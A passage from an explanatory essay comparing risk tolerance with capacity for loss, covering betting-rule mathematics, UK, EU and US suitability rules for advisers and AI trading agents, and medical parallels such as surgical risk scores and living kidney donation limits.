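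The same research suggests that Carla's caution may leave her worse off. According to the CFA Institute's account, at a risk aversion of four, holding no stocks for life reduces lifetime welfare by 7.9 percent, while holding only stocks reduces it by 0.56 percent.

A person's job may also expose them to the risk they are about to take. A business owner whose sales follow the economy already bears a risk similar to that of owning a lot of stock, while a government employee usually does not. Choi and colleagues adjust for this by subtracting βH/W from the share of savings held in stocks, where β measures how strongly lasting changes in pay follow the stock market. Suppose Ben's future earnings are worth $400,000, as much as his savings. If his pay is unrelated to the market, his stock share under the formula is 82 percent. If he works for a brokerage and β is 0.3, his share is 52 percent. By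 the same reasoning, an employee who holds her employer's shares could lose her job and her savings at the same time.

### Why repeated bets ruin people who could bear each one

Each of these formulas gives a limit that applies only at the moment it is calculated. Suppose Ana's agent allows any order that would leave her three months of spending, but checks each order against her original $12,000. It would approve a $4,500 trade and, if she lost that money, approve another of the same size. After two such losses she would have $3,000, or 1.2 months of spending. The agent has to recalculate the limit after every loss and count all the money still at risk.

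Repeated betting can ruin people even when every bet is in their favor. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) describes a gamble that increases wealth by 5 percent per round on average, yet someone who keeps playing loses about 5 percent per round. An example is a fair coin toss that raises wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. The average of the two multipliers, 1.5 and 0.6, is 1.05, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent per round.

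Ben could survive any one of these tosses, since a loss of 40 percent would leave him $240,000. If he stakes all his wealth on each of fifty tosses, his expected wealth is about $4.6 million. But with 25 heads and 25 tails, the typical result, he ends up with about $28,700, less than a year of essential spending. The average is high because a few very lucky players win enormous sums. Each loss shrinks the stake on which later gains build. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) describes this effect as fluctuations impairing growth over time.

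The size of the bet matters as much as the odds. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each to bet for half an hour on a simulated coin that they knew would land heads 60 percent of the time. They could keep up to $250. Betting a steady 10 to 20 percent of the balance on heads would have reached that limit about 95 percent of the time, but only 21 percent of the players reached it, and 28 percent went bust. Eighteen of the 61 players staked everything on a single toss.

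For this coin, the Kelly criterion, a betting rule, recommends staking 20 percent of the balance, which makes wealth grow fastest. Betting more slows growth, and above about 39 percent the typical player's wealth shrinks. According to *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018), a gambler who keeps betting more than a critical fraction of this kind is eventually ruined, and even the Kelly bet can bring very large losses along the way. Kelly's rule is the special case of Merton's in which r is 1, so it suits only people who tolerate more risk than most.

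### How many households have room for a loss

Ana is better off than many people. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 63 percent of American adults said they would pay an unexpected $400 bill entirely with cash or its equivalent, and 12 percent said they could not pay it at all. Fifty-five percent had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses. Another 15 percent could have covered three months by borrowing, selling things or using other savings, and 30 percent could not have done so.

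Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which took over this work from the Financial Services Authority, asked how long households could cover living costs without their main income, and without borrowing or asking family for help. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) gives these answers:

| Time a household could cover | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| Less than a week | 9% |
| A week to a month | 14% |
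| One to three months | 19% |
| Three to six months | 15% |
| Six months or longer | 34% |
| Don't know | 8% |

One in ten UK adults had no cash savings and another 21 percent had less than £1,000, according to the FCA's *More people have bank accounts*. Among people with erratic incomes, 25 percent could not last a week.

Estimates of capacity for loss depend heavily on the reserve an agent requires. On these figures, an agent that required a six-month reserve from everyone would conclude that most British adults cannot afford to risk anything. That may be right for a speculative trade with money they need soon, but it would be absurd to apply the same rule to every pension contribution, and doing so would keep people with modest savings out of the investments that could help them most.

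### Whether capacity for loss is objective

Capacity for loss is objective in that Ana's balance and rent don't depend on her mood. But no fact about her bank account determines m. Somebody has to choose it, and depending on that choice, she can afford to lose either $4,500 or nothing.

Estimating capacity for loss also requires deciding what counts as serious harm. The Financial Services Authority told firms to consider whether a loss would have a "materially detrimental effect" on the customer's standard of living, but people disagree about what is material. A $10,000 loss might only inconvenience Ana if she would happily move in with her sister for six months. The same loss could ruin the plans of another woman with the same accounts who is saving for an operation, or for a custody case in which she must show that she has a stable home. An agent cannot tell these cases apart without knowing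 what each woman cares about, so an estimate of capacity for loss always involves some judgment about a person's aims.

Many consequences of a loss do not depend on what Ana says. She will still owe rent, and a child who lives with her will still need to eat. These consequences keep her capacity for loss separate from her willingness to lose, even if the estimate depends on her aims. Without them, she could raise her capacity to whatever she is willing to lose by announcing that she needs no reserve. She has more say over which plans are essential, and the agent can ask about those without mentioning the trade. It can ask which bills she must keep paying, what she is saving for, and who would help her if her income stopped. Her answers will be more useful if she gives them before she has a trade in mind.

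Merton's formula contains r, so its result mixes Ben's taste for risk with his ability to bear it. To keep the two apart, an agent should first work out the reserve and the months of spending without using r.

People can give inconsistent answers to even simple questions about their means. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 50 percent of adults said they could cover an emergency expense of $2,000 or more from savings, but 55 percent said they had set aside enough for three months of expenses, which for many families would be far more than $2,000. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people were counting retirement money that they would use after losing a job but not for an emergency today.

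### What an agent can learn from account access

An agent with access to Ana's accounts can see her balance, add up her rent and loan payments, and measure how much her pay varies from month to month, without relying on her memory. Employers' retirement plans already use similar methods. Surz, in *Risk Capacity Used in PTDAs is Much More Dangerous Than Risk Tolerance*, lists the data some providers use to choose investments for members who never fill in a form: age, balance, salary, contributions and planned retirement date, sometimes with a spouse's income and outside assets. Surz, who sells a competing approach, argues that these data indicate how much risk members can bear but not how much they want, so providers who rely on them take all the risk the member can afford. The objection is sound despite Surz's commercial interest, because Carla's accounts look exactly like Ben's and so can't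 reveal any difference in how much risk they want.

Estimates of capacity for loss based on account data can also be too high or too low. The data omits family help, which is common. In the past year, 23 percent of American adults, and 47 percent of those under 30, had help with an expense from outside their household. The data also omits money held elsewhere, so an account that seems to be run recklessly may hold only a small part of a careful person's savings. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) shows that the players in Haghani and Dewey's game could reasonably have bet their whole balance if they had enough wealth outside the game.

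Other gaps make people look safer than they are. Ana may owe her brother $3,000 or have a tax bill coming, or half of the $12,000 may belong to someone else. Eighteen percent of American adults have medical debt, which may not appear in a bank feed until they start to pay it. The agent should therefore estimate Ana's capacity for loss as a range. A loss on the trade could leave her unable to repay a $3,000 debt that the agent cannot see, but she could get through the same loss if her parents would cover her rent. Asking her one question about debts and one about help from others would narrow the range more than another year of transactions would.

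More access also means less privacy. The payment records that show Ana's rent also show her doctor, her church, her lawyer and whom she sends money to, and a joint account exposes a partner who never agreed to share their data. The months-of-spending formula needs only five numbers, which Ana could type in herself or her bank could supply as totals without individual transactions. Typed figures are easier to get wrong, and easier for her to misstate deliberately if she badly wants the trade. This hardly matters for a $50 order. The agent has a much better reason to ask to see her balance when an order would take 83 percent of her savings, but even then it doesn't need to see whom she paid.

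## How financial advice combines the two

An adviser who knows how much risk a client wants and how much the client can afford to lose still has to combine the two into a single portfolio recommendation. The method hardly matters for Ben, whose two estimates agree, but it largely determines the advice for Ana and Carla, whose estimates conflict.

### Four rules

Suppose a firm scores clients from 1 to 10 on risk tolerance and capacity for loss, and offers ten portfolios, from all cash at 1 to all stocks at 10. Ana scores 9 for risk tolerance but 1 for capacity for loss, because her savings are below a six-month reserve. The table also includes a client who scores in the middle on both.

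| | Risk tolerance | Capacity for loss | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Carla | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Middling client | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging puts Ana in portfolio 5, which a firm would probably call "balanced" and keep about half in stocks. If stocks fell 40 percent, she would lose about $2,400, nearly a month of essential spending, from savings that were already too small. Carla asked for no risk but gets the same portfolio, which suits only the middling client.

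Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If T is the score for risk tolerance, C the score for capacity for loss and w the weight on T, the result is

wT + (1 − w)C = C + w(T − C).

A client who wants more risk than she can afford always ends up above C, by w times the gap. With w at a quarter, Ana still gets portfolio 3. Only a weight of zero keeps her at 1, but then the firm ignores what Ben and Carla want. Averaging lets high tolerance make up for low capacity, even though Ana's willingness to take risks doesn't help her pay her rent.

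In its 2011 review, the Financial Services Authority described tools firms used that merged attitude to risk, capacity for loss, age and length of investment into one output. It warned that arbitrary weights could cancel out a customer's preference or need. In some tools, a single answer, such as the customer's age, could rule out risk categories that might have suited them.

A firm can instead use a two-way table, which lists a portfolio for every combination. This one gives the share in stocks:

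| | Low risk tolerance | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low capacity for loss** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Medium** | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| **High** | 0% | 40% | 80% |

Anyone can check such a table before the firm uses it, and the firm can require a conversation with every client who, like Ana and Carla, lands in the top right or bottom left corner. But if the firm wrote 40 percent in both of those corners, it would be averaging tolerance and capacity again. Broad categories also create sudden jumps. The Financial Services Authority found a firm where one risk level allowed no stocks and the next allowed more than half, so it had nothing to offer a client in between.

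The third rule is to take the lower of the two scores. This protects Ana, but it assumes that a 4 for risk tolerance and a 4 for capacity for loss mean the same amount of risk. They usually don't, because a questionnaire score ranks people against one another while capacity for loss is a sum of money. An adviser can avoid this problem by expressing both as a loss in dollars. Ana would accept losing $10,000 but, with a six-month reserve, can afford to lose nothing, so her limit is zero. Ben would accept losing $10,000 and could afford to lose $385,000, so his limit is $10,000. Carla's limit is also zero, but only because she is unwilling to lose anything.

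The fourth rule treats capacity for loss as a ceiling and risk tolerance as a choice beneath it. It produces the same numbers as the third rule, but it also shows whether capacity or tolerance sets each limit, which matters when a client objects. Ana can raise her ceiling by saving more or paying off a debt, but not by filling in the questionnaire again with bolder answers. Carla's limit comes from her risk tolerance, so she can change it whenever she likes. Finding that Carla could afford to lose $385,000 gives an adviser no reason to recommend risking that much.

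A ceiling also limits the damage from noisy answers. If Ana answered 7 instead of 9 when asked again, averaging would move her from portfolio 5 to portfolio 4, but a ceiling would keep her at 1. If Ben's answer dropped, his portfolio would drop by the same amount, but he can afford a mistake. The rule helps a client like Carla less if her 1 was a mistake, because it doesn't correct answers that are too cautious.

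One person may need different ceilings for different pots of money. The Financial Services Authority notes that a customer may want less risk for short-term savings than for a pension. Ana's ceiling of zero applies to the money she lives on, not to her pension.

### What European law requires

European law comes close to the ceiling rule without naming it. The main statute is MiFID II, a 2014 EU directive on financial markets. Under Article 25(2), a firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must recommend to a client what is "in accordance with his risk tolerance and ability to bear losses."

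Article 54 of a more detailed EU regulation divides this into three tests. Britain carried over the section containing it, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, when it left the EU. A transaction must meet the client's objectives, including their risk tolerance. The client must be financially able to bear the risks. The client must also have enough experience and knowledge to understand them, though in a managed portfolio this can mean the risks of the portfolio as a whole. The transaction must pass all three tests, so the results cannot be averaged. Ana's trade may well meet her objectives, and she may fully understand it, but it fails the second test because she cannot afford the possible loss.

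If nothing on offer is suitable, the firm must not recommend anything or decide to trade. The same article requires advisers to give retail clients a report explaining how the recommendation suits them, including how it fits their attitude to risk and capacity for loss.

A client can't waive these protections. According to ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), firms should not suggest that the client decides what is suitable, or ask the client to confirm that a product is suitable. Any agreement meant to limit the firm's responsibility for the assessment breaks the rules. When Ana says that losing everything would be acceptable, that is evidence of her risk tolerance, but the adviser still has to assess the rest. If a client wants sustainable investments and the firm has none that match, the law lets the client relax that preference for a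 particular recommendation, but ESMA reminds firms that this exception applies to no other part of the assessment.

ESMA also wants firms to rely less on clients' opinions of themselves. A firm should ask clients about their income and debts rather than whether they think they have enough money to invest. It should also ask how large a loss they would accept over a given period, instead of whether they feel comfortable with risk. It should then compare the answers and contact the client about any serious contradiction, such as an aggressive attitude to risk in someone with little knowledge or experience.

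A determined client might go back and change their answers. ESMA suggests that firms check whether a client's profile changed just before an investment, and refer such cases to their control staff. ESMA mainly worries that firms will coax clients into changing their profiles. Its *MiFID II Supervisory briefing* (2018) prompts supervisors to consider whether sales staff stand to gain from doing so. But checking for recent profile changes would also catch Ana if she lowered her stated rent to get her trade through.

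These duties also cover robo-advice, which is investment advice or portfolio management through an automated system that clients use directly. Automation does not reduce the firm's responsibility under Article 54. ESMA expects clients to overestimate their knowledge more often when no human is involved, and suggests that online questionnaires alert clients to inconsistent answers or flag those answers for staff. If a firm fills in answers from a client's past transactions, it should use only objective information and let the client correct it. Firms should test their algorithms regularly and be ready to suspend advice if they find an error likely to make it unsuitable.

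ESMA comes closest to rejecting averages outright in its guidance on two or more people who invest together. If they can't agree whose circumstances count, the firm should use the weakest finances and the most conservative aims among them, or decline to serve them. Averaging their knowledge would probably breach the firm's duty to act in their best interests. This guidance concerns several people rather than two scores for one person, but the objection is similar because an average would hide the weakness that matters.

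### What American law requires

American rules are less explicit about how to combine the two. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest has required brokers who recommend an investment to a retail customer to have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in the customer's best interest. They must consider the customer's investment profile, which includes their financial situation, need for ready money, time horizon and risk tolerance. The regulation does not specify what to do when these factors conflict.

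Rule 2111 of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, is an older suitability rule that now applies where Regulation Best Interest does not, for example to recommendations to institutions. It comes closer to setting a ceiling, because a broker may not recommend a purchase without a reasonable basis to believe that the customer has the financial ability to meet the commitment. Both rules also require brokers to consider whether a series of recommended trades is excessive together, even if each would be acceptable alone. This partly addresses the problem of Ana's fifty small orders, but only if the broker recommended them.

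The SEC's guide to asset allocation for ordinary investors defines risk tolerance as both a person's ability and their willingness to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. A broker who uses that definition and asks for a single score may never notice that Ana has only one of the two.

### Clients who are more cautious than their goals

An adviser would face a different contradiction with Carla. One of ESMA's examples is a client with a prudent risk profile but ambitious objectives, and ESMA again tells the firm to contact the client and resolve the contradiction.

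Suppose Carla has $400,000 and wants to have $600,000 in today's money in twenty years. If her savings only keep pace with inflation, she will have to add $10,000 a year, also in today's money. If they earn 2 percent a year more than inflation, they will reach about $594,000 without further saving. The adviser can show her these figures and let her decide whether to save more, settle for less, wait longer or take some risk. Inflation-linked government bonds might be a good compromise for someone who fears a market crash but hasn't thought about rising prices, though selling them early can mean a loss.

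She may look at all this and still want cash. The adviser can't raise her risk score to whatever the goal requires, because the portfolio would carry more risk than she is willing to take. The Financial Services Authority expected firms to identify customers who were best suited to cash because they were unwilling *or* unable to risk a loss, while recognizing that inflation can erode their money. One firm's method failed to filter out people who were unwilling to lose any capital.

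Advice to stay in cash still needs a justification. According to ESMA, the suitability rules cover recommendations to hold an investment or not to buy one, as well as recommendations to buy. An adviser who writes down "no risk" and leaves Carla's money where it is may have respected her words without checking whether they fit her aims. The law firm RPC, in *FSA suitability seminar* (2011), expected complaints from cautious clients who pay for a long assessment and are then told to leave their money alone. The prospect of such complaints gives advisers a commercial reason to find some appetite for risk in people like Carla.

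### What the British regulator found

The Financial Services Authority went back to firms' investment files that it had examined between March 2008 and September 2010. Of 366 files that failed the suitability requirements, 199 (54 percent) failed because the investment did not match the customer's attitude to risk.

All 366 files had already failed, so that figure does not show how often advice was unsuitable. The sample was also not representative, and in some cases the regulator had concentrated on higher-risk firms. The count combines clients who took more risk than they wanted with those who took more than they could afford. Elsewhere in the review, the regulator describes the same group as cases that did not meet the risk a customer was "willing and able to take." The evidence on capacity for loss is therefore qualitative. Most firms considered the customer's attitude to risk, but many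 failed to take proper account of capacity for loss.

The regulator also examined 11 risk-profiling tools and found that nine had features likely to produce a wrong result in certain circumstances. It did not measure how often those circumstances arose. It described weaknesses both in tools and in firms' own questionnaires. For example, suppose a questionnaire has ten questions, each scored from 1 to 5, with 3 for "neither yes nor no." A customer who understands none of them and always chooses the middle answer will score 30 out of 50, and the firm will record a moderate appetite for risk. In other questionnaires, changing any one answer could move a customer into a higher risk category.

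The regulator preferred firms to assess attitude to risk and capacity for loss in separate processes. It also praised a tool that asked about each concept several times and prompted the adviser to discuss conflicting answers. Another firm tracked how often its advisers departed from the tool's result, which would reveal both a bad tool and an adviser who always rated clients as more willing to take risk than their answers suggested. According to Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability*, the final guidance of March 2011 changed the wording of the January draft only slightly.

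### How human advisers choose portfolios

Even an adviser who collects all the right information may make little use of it. Stephen Foerster and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied the portfolios of Canadian households with financial advisers. More risk-tolerant clients held more stocks, but client characteristics, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial knowledge, together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the share of their portfolios in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30 percent.

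Some of the gap may be harmless. Answers about risk tolerance are noisy, so a good adviser would not follow them exactly, and the records probably missed facts that came up in conversation. Clients might also choose advisers who think as they do. Foerster and colleagues tested this by following clients who changed advisers, and found that the adviser still mattered. The adviser's own portfolio was often the best predictor of the client's, since advisers who held more stocks also put their clients into more stocks. Clients paid about 2.5 percent of their assets a year, which is a lot for advice with so little tailoring.

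Most of the Canadian advisers studied in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) seem to have believed in what they recommended, rather than just selling whatever paid them best. They typically invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. They traded often, chased recent returns and bought expensive funds, and their own results after fees were about as poor as their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had customers to persuade.

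Rules about conflicts of interest do little to correct a sincere mistake. Ana could meet an honest adviser who loves risk and sees nothing odd in her trade, while Carla could meet one who keeps everything in cash and thinks Carla is being sensible. An AI agent trained on advisers' recommendations would learn much of the advisers' own taste for risk along with whatever they knew about their clients.

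### Whether the rules are paternalistic

*What is suitability?*, by the law firm RPC, argues that the British guidance may encourage paternalism, because it apparently means customers should not take more risk than they have the capacity for, even if they want to. RPC also criticized the regulator for not discussing clients who can bear little risk but need to take a lot of it to reach their goals.

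On the second point, the regulator answered that clients have to scale back or give up some goals. According to RPC's account of the May 2011 seminar, the panel recognized that a goal may require risk but repeated that advisers might have to manage clients' expectations. The regulator's head of conduct risk said that low interest rates had led many clients to want risks they were often unable to take. An official from the financial ombudsman service added that the service looked at a client's prospects of replacing lost money. These answers are reasonable for someone like Ana.

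The charge of paternalism is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on what the firm does. An adviser who won't recommend Ana's trade hasn't stopped her from making it. She asked for a professional opinion, and it would be bad advice to tell her the trade suits her when it would leave her unable to pay next month's rent. A portfolio management firm controls her account, so its refusal can prevent the trade there. Even then, Ana hired the firm to exercise judgment and can usually take her money elsewhere. The objection would be much stronger if the law required every broker to refuse her, which it does not.

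### When the duties fall away

The full suitability test applies only when a firm advises a client or manages a portfolio. For other investment services, Article 25 of MiFID II requires a weaker appropriateness test, which checks whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the product. If the client fails, the firm must warn them, but the client may ask to go ahead anyway. Article 56 of the detailed regulation requires the firm to record the warning, the client's request and whether the firm accepted the request.

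Firms can skip even this check for execution-only orders, provided the client places the order on their own initiative and the firm makes clear that it will not assess whether the product is appropriate. The exemption covers simpler products, such as listed shares and ordinary investment funds, but not lending the client money to buy them.

| Service in the EU | What the firm checks | If Ana's trade fails |
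|---|---|---|
| Advice or portfolio management | Objectives, risk tolerance, ability to bear losses, knowledge and experience | The firm may not recommend it or decide to make it |
| Other services, such as orders for complex products | Knowledge and experience | The firm must warn her but may proceed |
| Execution-only orders for simpler products | Nothing about suitability or appropriateness | No test to fail |

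The appropriateness test doesn't cover Ana's savings or rent, so she passes if she understands her trade. She can also put the whole $10,000 into shares of one struggling company without a test, because the shares count as "simple." That label depends on how easy a product is to understand and sell and whether she could lose more than she paid, not on how much of her savings she spends. Her protection therefore depends on which service she uses, even though her finances are the same.

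American law is similar. Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation, so it does not cover an order a customer places unprompted in a self-directed account. Customers may also reject a broker's recommendation and place a different order. Apart from some private investments, for which buyers must pass a wealth test, American law mostly leaves people free to make trades they cannot afford. Whether a broker has further duties when a customer's AI agent sends the order is a separate question.

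The EU recently came close to changing its rules. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) describes a package that would have required firms to get an express request from the client before proceeding after a failed appropriateness test. It would also have let advisers recommend cheap, simple, well-diversified products without fully assessing a client's knowledge or existing portfolio. That change might have helped cautious savers like Carla get basic advice, but it would not have affected execution-only orders like Ana's. The European Parliament unexpectedly rejected the investor-protection directive in November 2026, and *Plenary round-up* (2026), from the Parliament's research service, EPRS, reports that the file is now with the Council, which represents the member states. ESMA separately plans to simplify both checks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU watchdog targets retail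 investor barriers, from complex rules to hidden fees*.

The hardest case for an adviser is a client who understands the advice and still wants the opposite. British regulators call such a person an insistent client. The Financial Conduct Authority's handbook allows a firm to carry out the client's wishes, but the firm should first give a suitable recommendation, then explain clearly that it does not recommend what the client wants, why, and what the risks are. The client should acknowledge this, preferably in their own words, which is a better sign of understanding than a ticked box. Ana might write, "If this fails I will have $2,000 left and can't pay the rent in full next month." The firm may still turn her away, and many British advisers refuse insistent clients because they fear later complaints.

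## How medicine treats patients who accept a high risk

A surgeon can turn away a patient who wants an operation that seems too dangerous, just as a financial adviser can turn away an insistent client. Doctors also see patients who refuse treatment that would probably save their lives. In both cases, doctors need to know how much risk the patient accepts and how much harm the patient's body could withstand.

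### How researchers measure accepted risk

The classic method is the standard gamble, which comes from the theory of expected utility. A patient imagines living with a chronic illness for the rest of their life, or taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. The interviewer varies p until the patient finds the two options equally good. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, life with the illness is worth

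p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

A patient who is indifferent at p = 0.85 would accept up to a 15 percent risk of death for a cure. Researchers call this the maximum acceptable risk, the highest risk a person would tolerate for a given benefit. This measure doesn't show why the person would tolerate the risk, since a cautious patient in constant pain and a bold patient with a milder illness might both answer 15 percent.

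The threshold technique uses more realistic risks than instant death. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, participants imagined that they had joint pain and a 60 percent chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. A year of treatment would cut that chance to 20 percent but carried three risks. The researchers raised or lowered one of these risks, keeping the other two fixed, until the participant's choice changed. Someone who accepts the treatment at a 5 percent risk of a side effect and refuses it at 10 percent has a maximum acceptable risk between the two. *Different diseases, different needs* used the technique to ask about gene therapy for inherited metabolic disorders. Representatives answered for some patients, so some results describe the risk one person would accept for another.

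In a discrete-choice study, patients choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differ in several ways at once. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature matters. If an extra year of benefit is worth b to patients and an extra percentage point of risk costs them c, then

maximum acceptable risk = b × (extra years) / c.

*Patient Benefit-Risk Tradeoffs for Radioactive Iodine-Refractory Differentiated Thyroid Cancer Treatments* applies the same idea but lets the value of extra time depend on how much time a patient already has.

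*Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer* reports a survey of Japanese patients about treatment after surgical removal of the bladder. The hypothetical treatments offered one to three years free of disease and differed in dosing schedule, annual cost, and the risks of fatigue and serious side effects. To go from one disease-free year to two, patients would accept a 40 percent risk of serious side effects (95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 50 percent). They would accept a 72 percent risk to go from one year to three, but a much lower risk to go from two to three. Because the choices were hypothetical, patients may have accepted more risk than they would in a hospital, as Holt and Laury found for choices about money.

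Most such estimates consider one risk at a time. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that patients have to accept all of a treatment's risks together. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* estimated joint limits for people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. CAR-T is a treatment that modifies a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. For two more years without a relapse, and with only minor limits on daily life, patients would accept a 30 percent risk of hospitalization for severe side effects if the treatment never killed anyone. Alternatively, they would accept an 8 percent risk of death if it never put anyone in the hospital. If the limit between those two points is a straight line, it includes these combinations:

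| Risk of death from treatment | Highest acceptable risk of hospitalization |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 2% | 22.5% |
| 4% | 15% |
| 8% | 0% |

A doctor who read the two limits separately might offer a treatment with both a 30 percent risk of hospitalization and an 8 percent risk of death, which is twice the risk these patients would accept. An agent that asks Ana about each of her trades separately could make the same mistake.

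The limits also leave out many patients, because the researchers could calculate them only for those who traded risks against benefits. Another group mostly chose whatever minimized the risk of death, and some people's choices were too inconsistent to reveal much. Younger patients with a four-year degree were more likely to trade, and older patients without one were more likely to avoid the risk of death. The 8 percent figure would badly misrepresent a patient who wants no such risk.

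Regulators use surveys of the risks patients will accept to help decide whether a treatment should be available. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an implanted device that reduces hunger by blocking a nerve, even though it had missed its main weight-loss target in a trial. The agency took into account a survey it had sponsored, in which some patients accepted the device's risks for the weight loss it was likely to produce. Approval lets those patients choose the device without requiring anyone else to use it. A survey is much weaker evidence about any one person. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, argues that people who decide for patients should defer to the patients' attitudes to risk when those attitudes are known, but a doctor can't tell from an average what a particular patient wants.

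### What a body can withstand

Doctors assess a patient's ability to survive an operation separately from the patient's willingness to have it. They often speak of physiological reserve, the extra work an organ or the whole body can do under stress. Like savings, this reserve may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, so two people can feel equally well at home even if only one has a heart that can cope with major surgery.

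Surgical risk scores use a patient's history to give a rough probability of complications. The Revised Cardiac Risk Index, which Thomas Lee and colleagues published in 1999, gives one point each for high-risk surgery, coronary heart disease, heart failure, a previous stroke or mini-stroke, insulin treatment and poor kidney function. When the researchers checked the index on 1,422 patients, major heart complications occurred in 0.4 percent of those with no points, 0.9 percent with one, 7 percent with two and 11 percent with three or more.

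Such scores count diseases, so they can miss a general loss of strength, which doctors call frailty. One common scale measures frailty by weight loss, weak grip, exhaustion, low activity and slow walking. The surgeon Martin Makary and colleagues (2010) used it on 594 patients aged 65 or over before planned surgery. Frail patients had about two and a half times the odds of a complication compared with non-frail patients. Those who had been living at home were also far more likely to move to a nursing or assisted-living facility afterwards. Adding frailty to existing risk scores improved the predictions. The study doesn't establish how much of the harm frailty itself caused, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate mainly needs the prediction.

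What counts as serious harm in medicine depends partly on the person, as it does with money. Some people would accept a wound infection without much worry but would rather die than leave home permanently. A risk score for heart complications gives them little information about the outcome they fear most.

### A willing donor and a center's limit

Living kidney donation is the closest medical parallel to Ana's trade. Donors are willing and usually well informed, and they ask a professional to do something that could harm them. They get no physical benefit from the operation, and a kidney does not grow back.

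*KDIGO Clinical Practice Guideline on the Evaluation and Care of Living Kidney Donors* (Lentine, Kasiske and colleagues, 2017) is the main international guidance on the subject, written for the organization Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes. It recommends that each transplant center choose in advance the highest risk it will accept, express it as an absolute probability where possible, and apply it to every candidate donor. As under the ceiling rule in financial advice, the center declines candidates whose estimated risk is above the limit and lets those below it decide for themselves.

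The guideline illustrates the rule with a limit of 5 percent on the lifetime risk of kidney failure after donation. Over 15 years, American donors had 3.5 to 5.3 times the risk projected for similar healthy people who kept both kidneys, depending on sex and race. If the same multiples hold for life, a candidate's lifetime risk *without* donating has to be below roughly 1.0 to 1.5 percent. Three imaginary candidates show how this works:

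| Lifetime risk without donating | Lifetime risk after donating | Result under a 5 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2.8–4.2% | The candidate decides |
| 1.2% | 4.2–6.4% | Depends on which multiple applies |
| 2.0% | 7.0–10.6% | The center declines |

The estimate of risk without donation comes from an online calculator that combines ten facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure, smoking and kidney function. Researchers built it using data from 4.9 million people in seven groups. Median follow-up ranged from 4 to 16 years, so a lifetime figure for a 25-year-old is mostly extrapolation. The projected lifetime risk is highest for the youngest candidates because they have the most years left in which to develop kidney disease. In finance, being young usually has the opposite effect, because young people have more time to earn back a loss.

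A 5 percent limit would be well above the average donor's risk. *Assessing Renal Function for Kidney Donation. How Low Is Too Low?* gives an estimated lifetime risk of 90 in 10,000 for donors, 14 in 10,000 for healthy people who don't donate, and 326 in 10,000 for the general population. Donors face about six times the risk of equally healthy people who don't donate. Their risk is still less than a third of the general population's because doctors select them for good health. Someone who heard only one of these comparisons could misjudge the danger.

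Other risks are even harder to estimate for one person. Among 80,347 American donors, 25 died within 90 days, or about 1 in 3,000. For donors with a history of high blood pressure, the estimate was 1 in 270, but it was based on two deaths, and its confidence interval ran from 1 in 75 to 1 in 2,220. A center with a limit of 1 in 1,000 could not tell from these data whether such a donor's risk was above or below the limit.

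The guideline also protects people who could safely donate but don't want to. Candidates can withdraw at any stage. The center should keep their reasons confidential and help them tell the intended recipient if they find that hard. Similarly, Carla doesn't have to buy stocks just because she has savings.

In practice, many centers have no numerical limit on donor risk. *Landscape of current practices and future perspectives in living donor kidney donation* (Kousios, Baas and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a survey of 124 European centers, in which 54 percent did not use online calculators of kidney failure risk. For donors' body mass index, 39 percent used a cutoff of 30 and 42 percent used 35, so a willing donor with an index of 32 might be accepted at some centers but not others. Most centers also offered help with losing weight, which may let a candidate meet the cutoff. Centers agreed more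 about some other conditions. They generally excluded people with diabetes, according to *Living Kidney Donation Practices in Europe*, which reports the survey in full.

KDIGO's *living kidney donor* page still lists the 2017 guideline. *What's new in living kidney donation, evaluation and counseling* (Clark, 2026) relays a news report on a review by Lentine and others of research since then. They mention genetic testing, a formula for kidney function that leaves out race, and newer guidelines on blood pressure as changes KDIGO might consider in a future update. Kousios and colleagues list acceptable risk limits for less healthy donors among the questions that still need research.

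### Whether the center should refuse

Lentine and colleagues write, "Donor candidate autonomy does not overrule medical judgment." A bad outcome harms the donor and the recipient and can damage public trust in donation. Mamode, Van Assche and colleagues (2022), in *Donor Autonomy and Self-Sacrifice in Living Organ Donation*, add that a donor's death on the operating table would profoundly affect the surgical team and could put the whole program at risk. The surgeon has to operate and live with the result, so the decision isn't the donor's alone.

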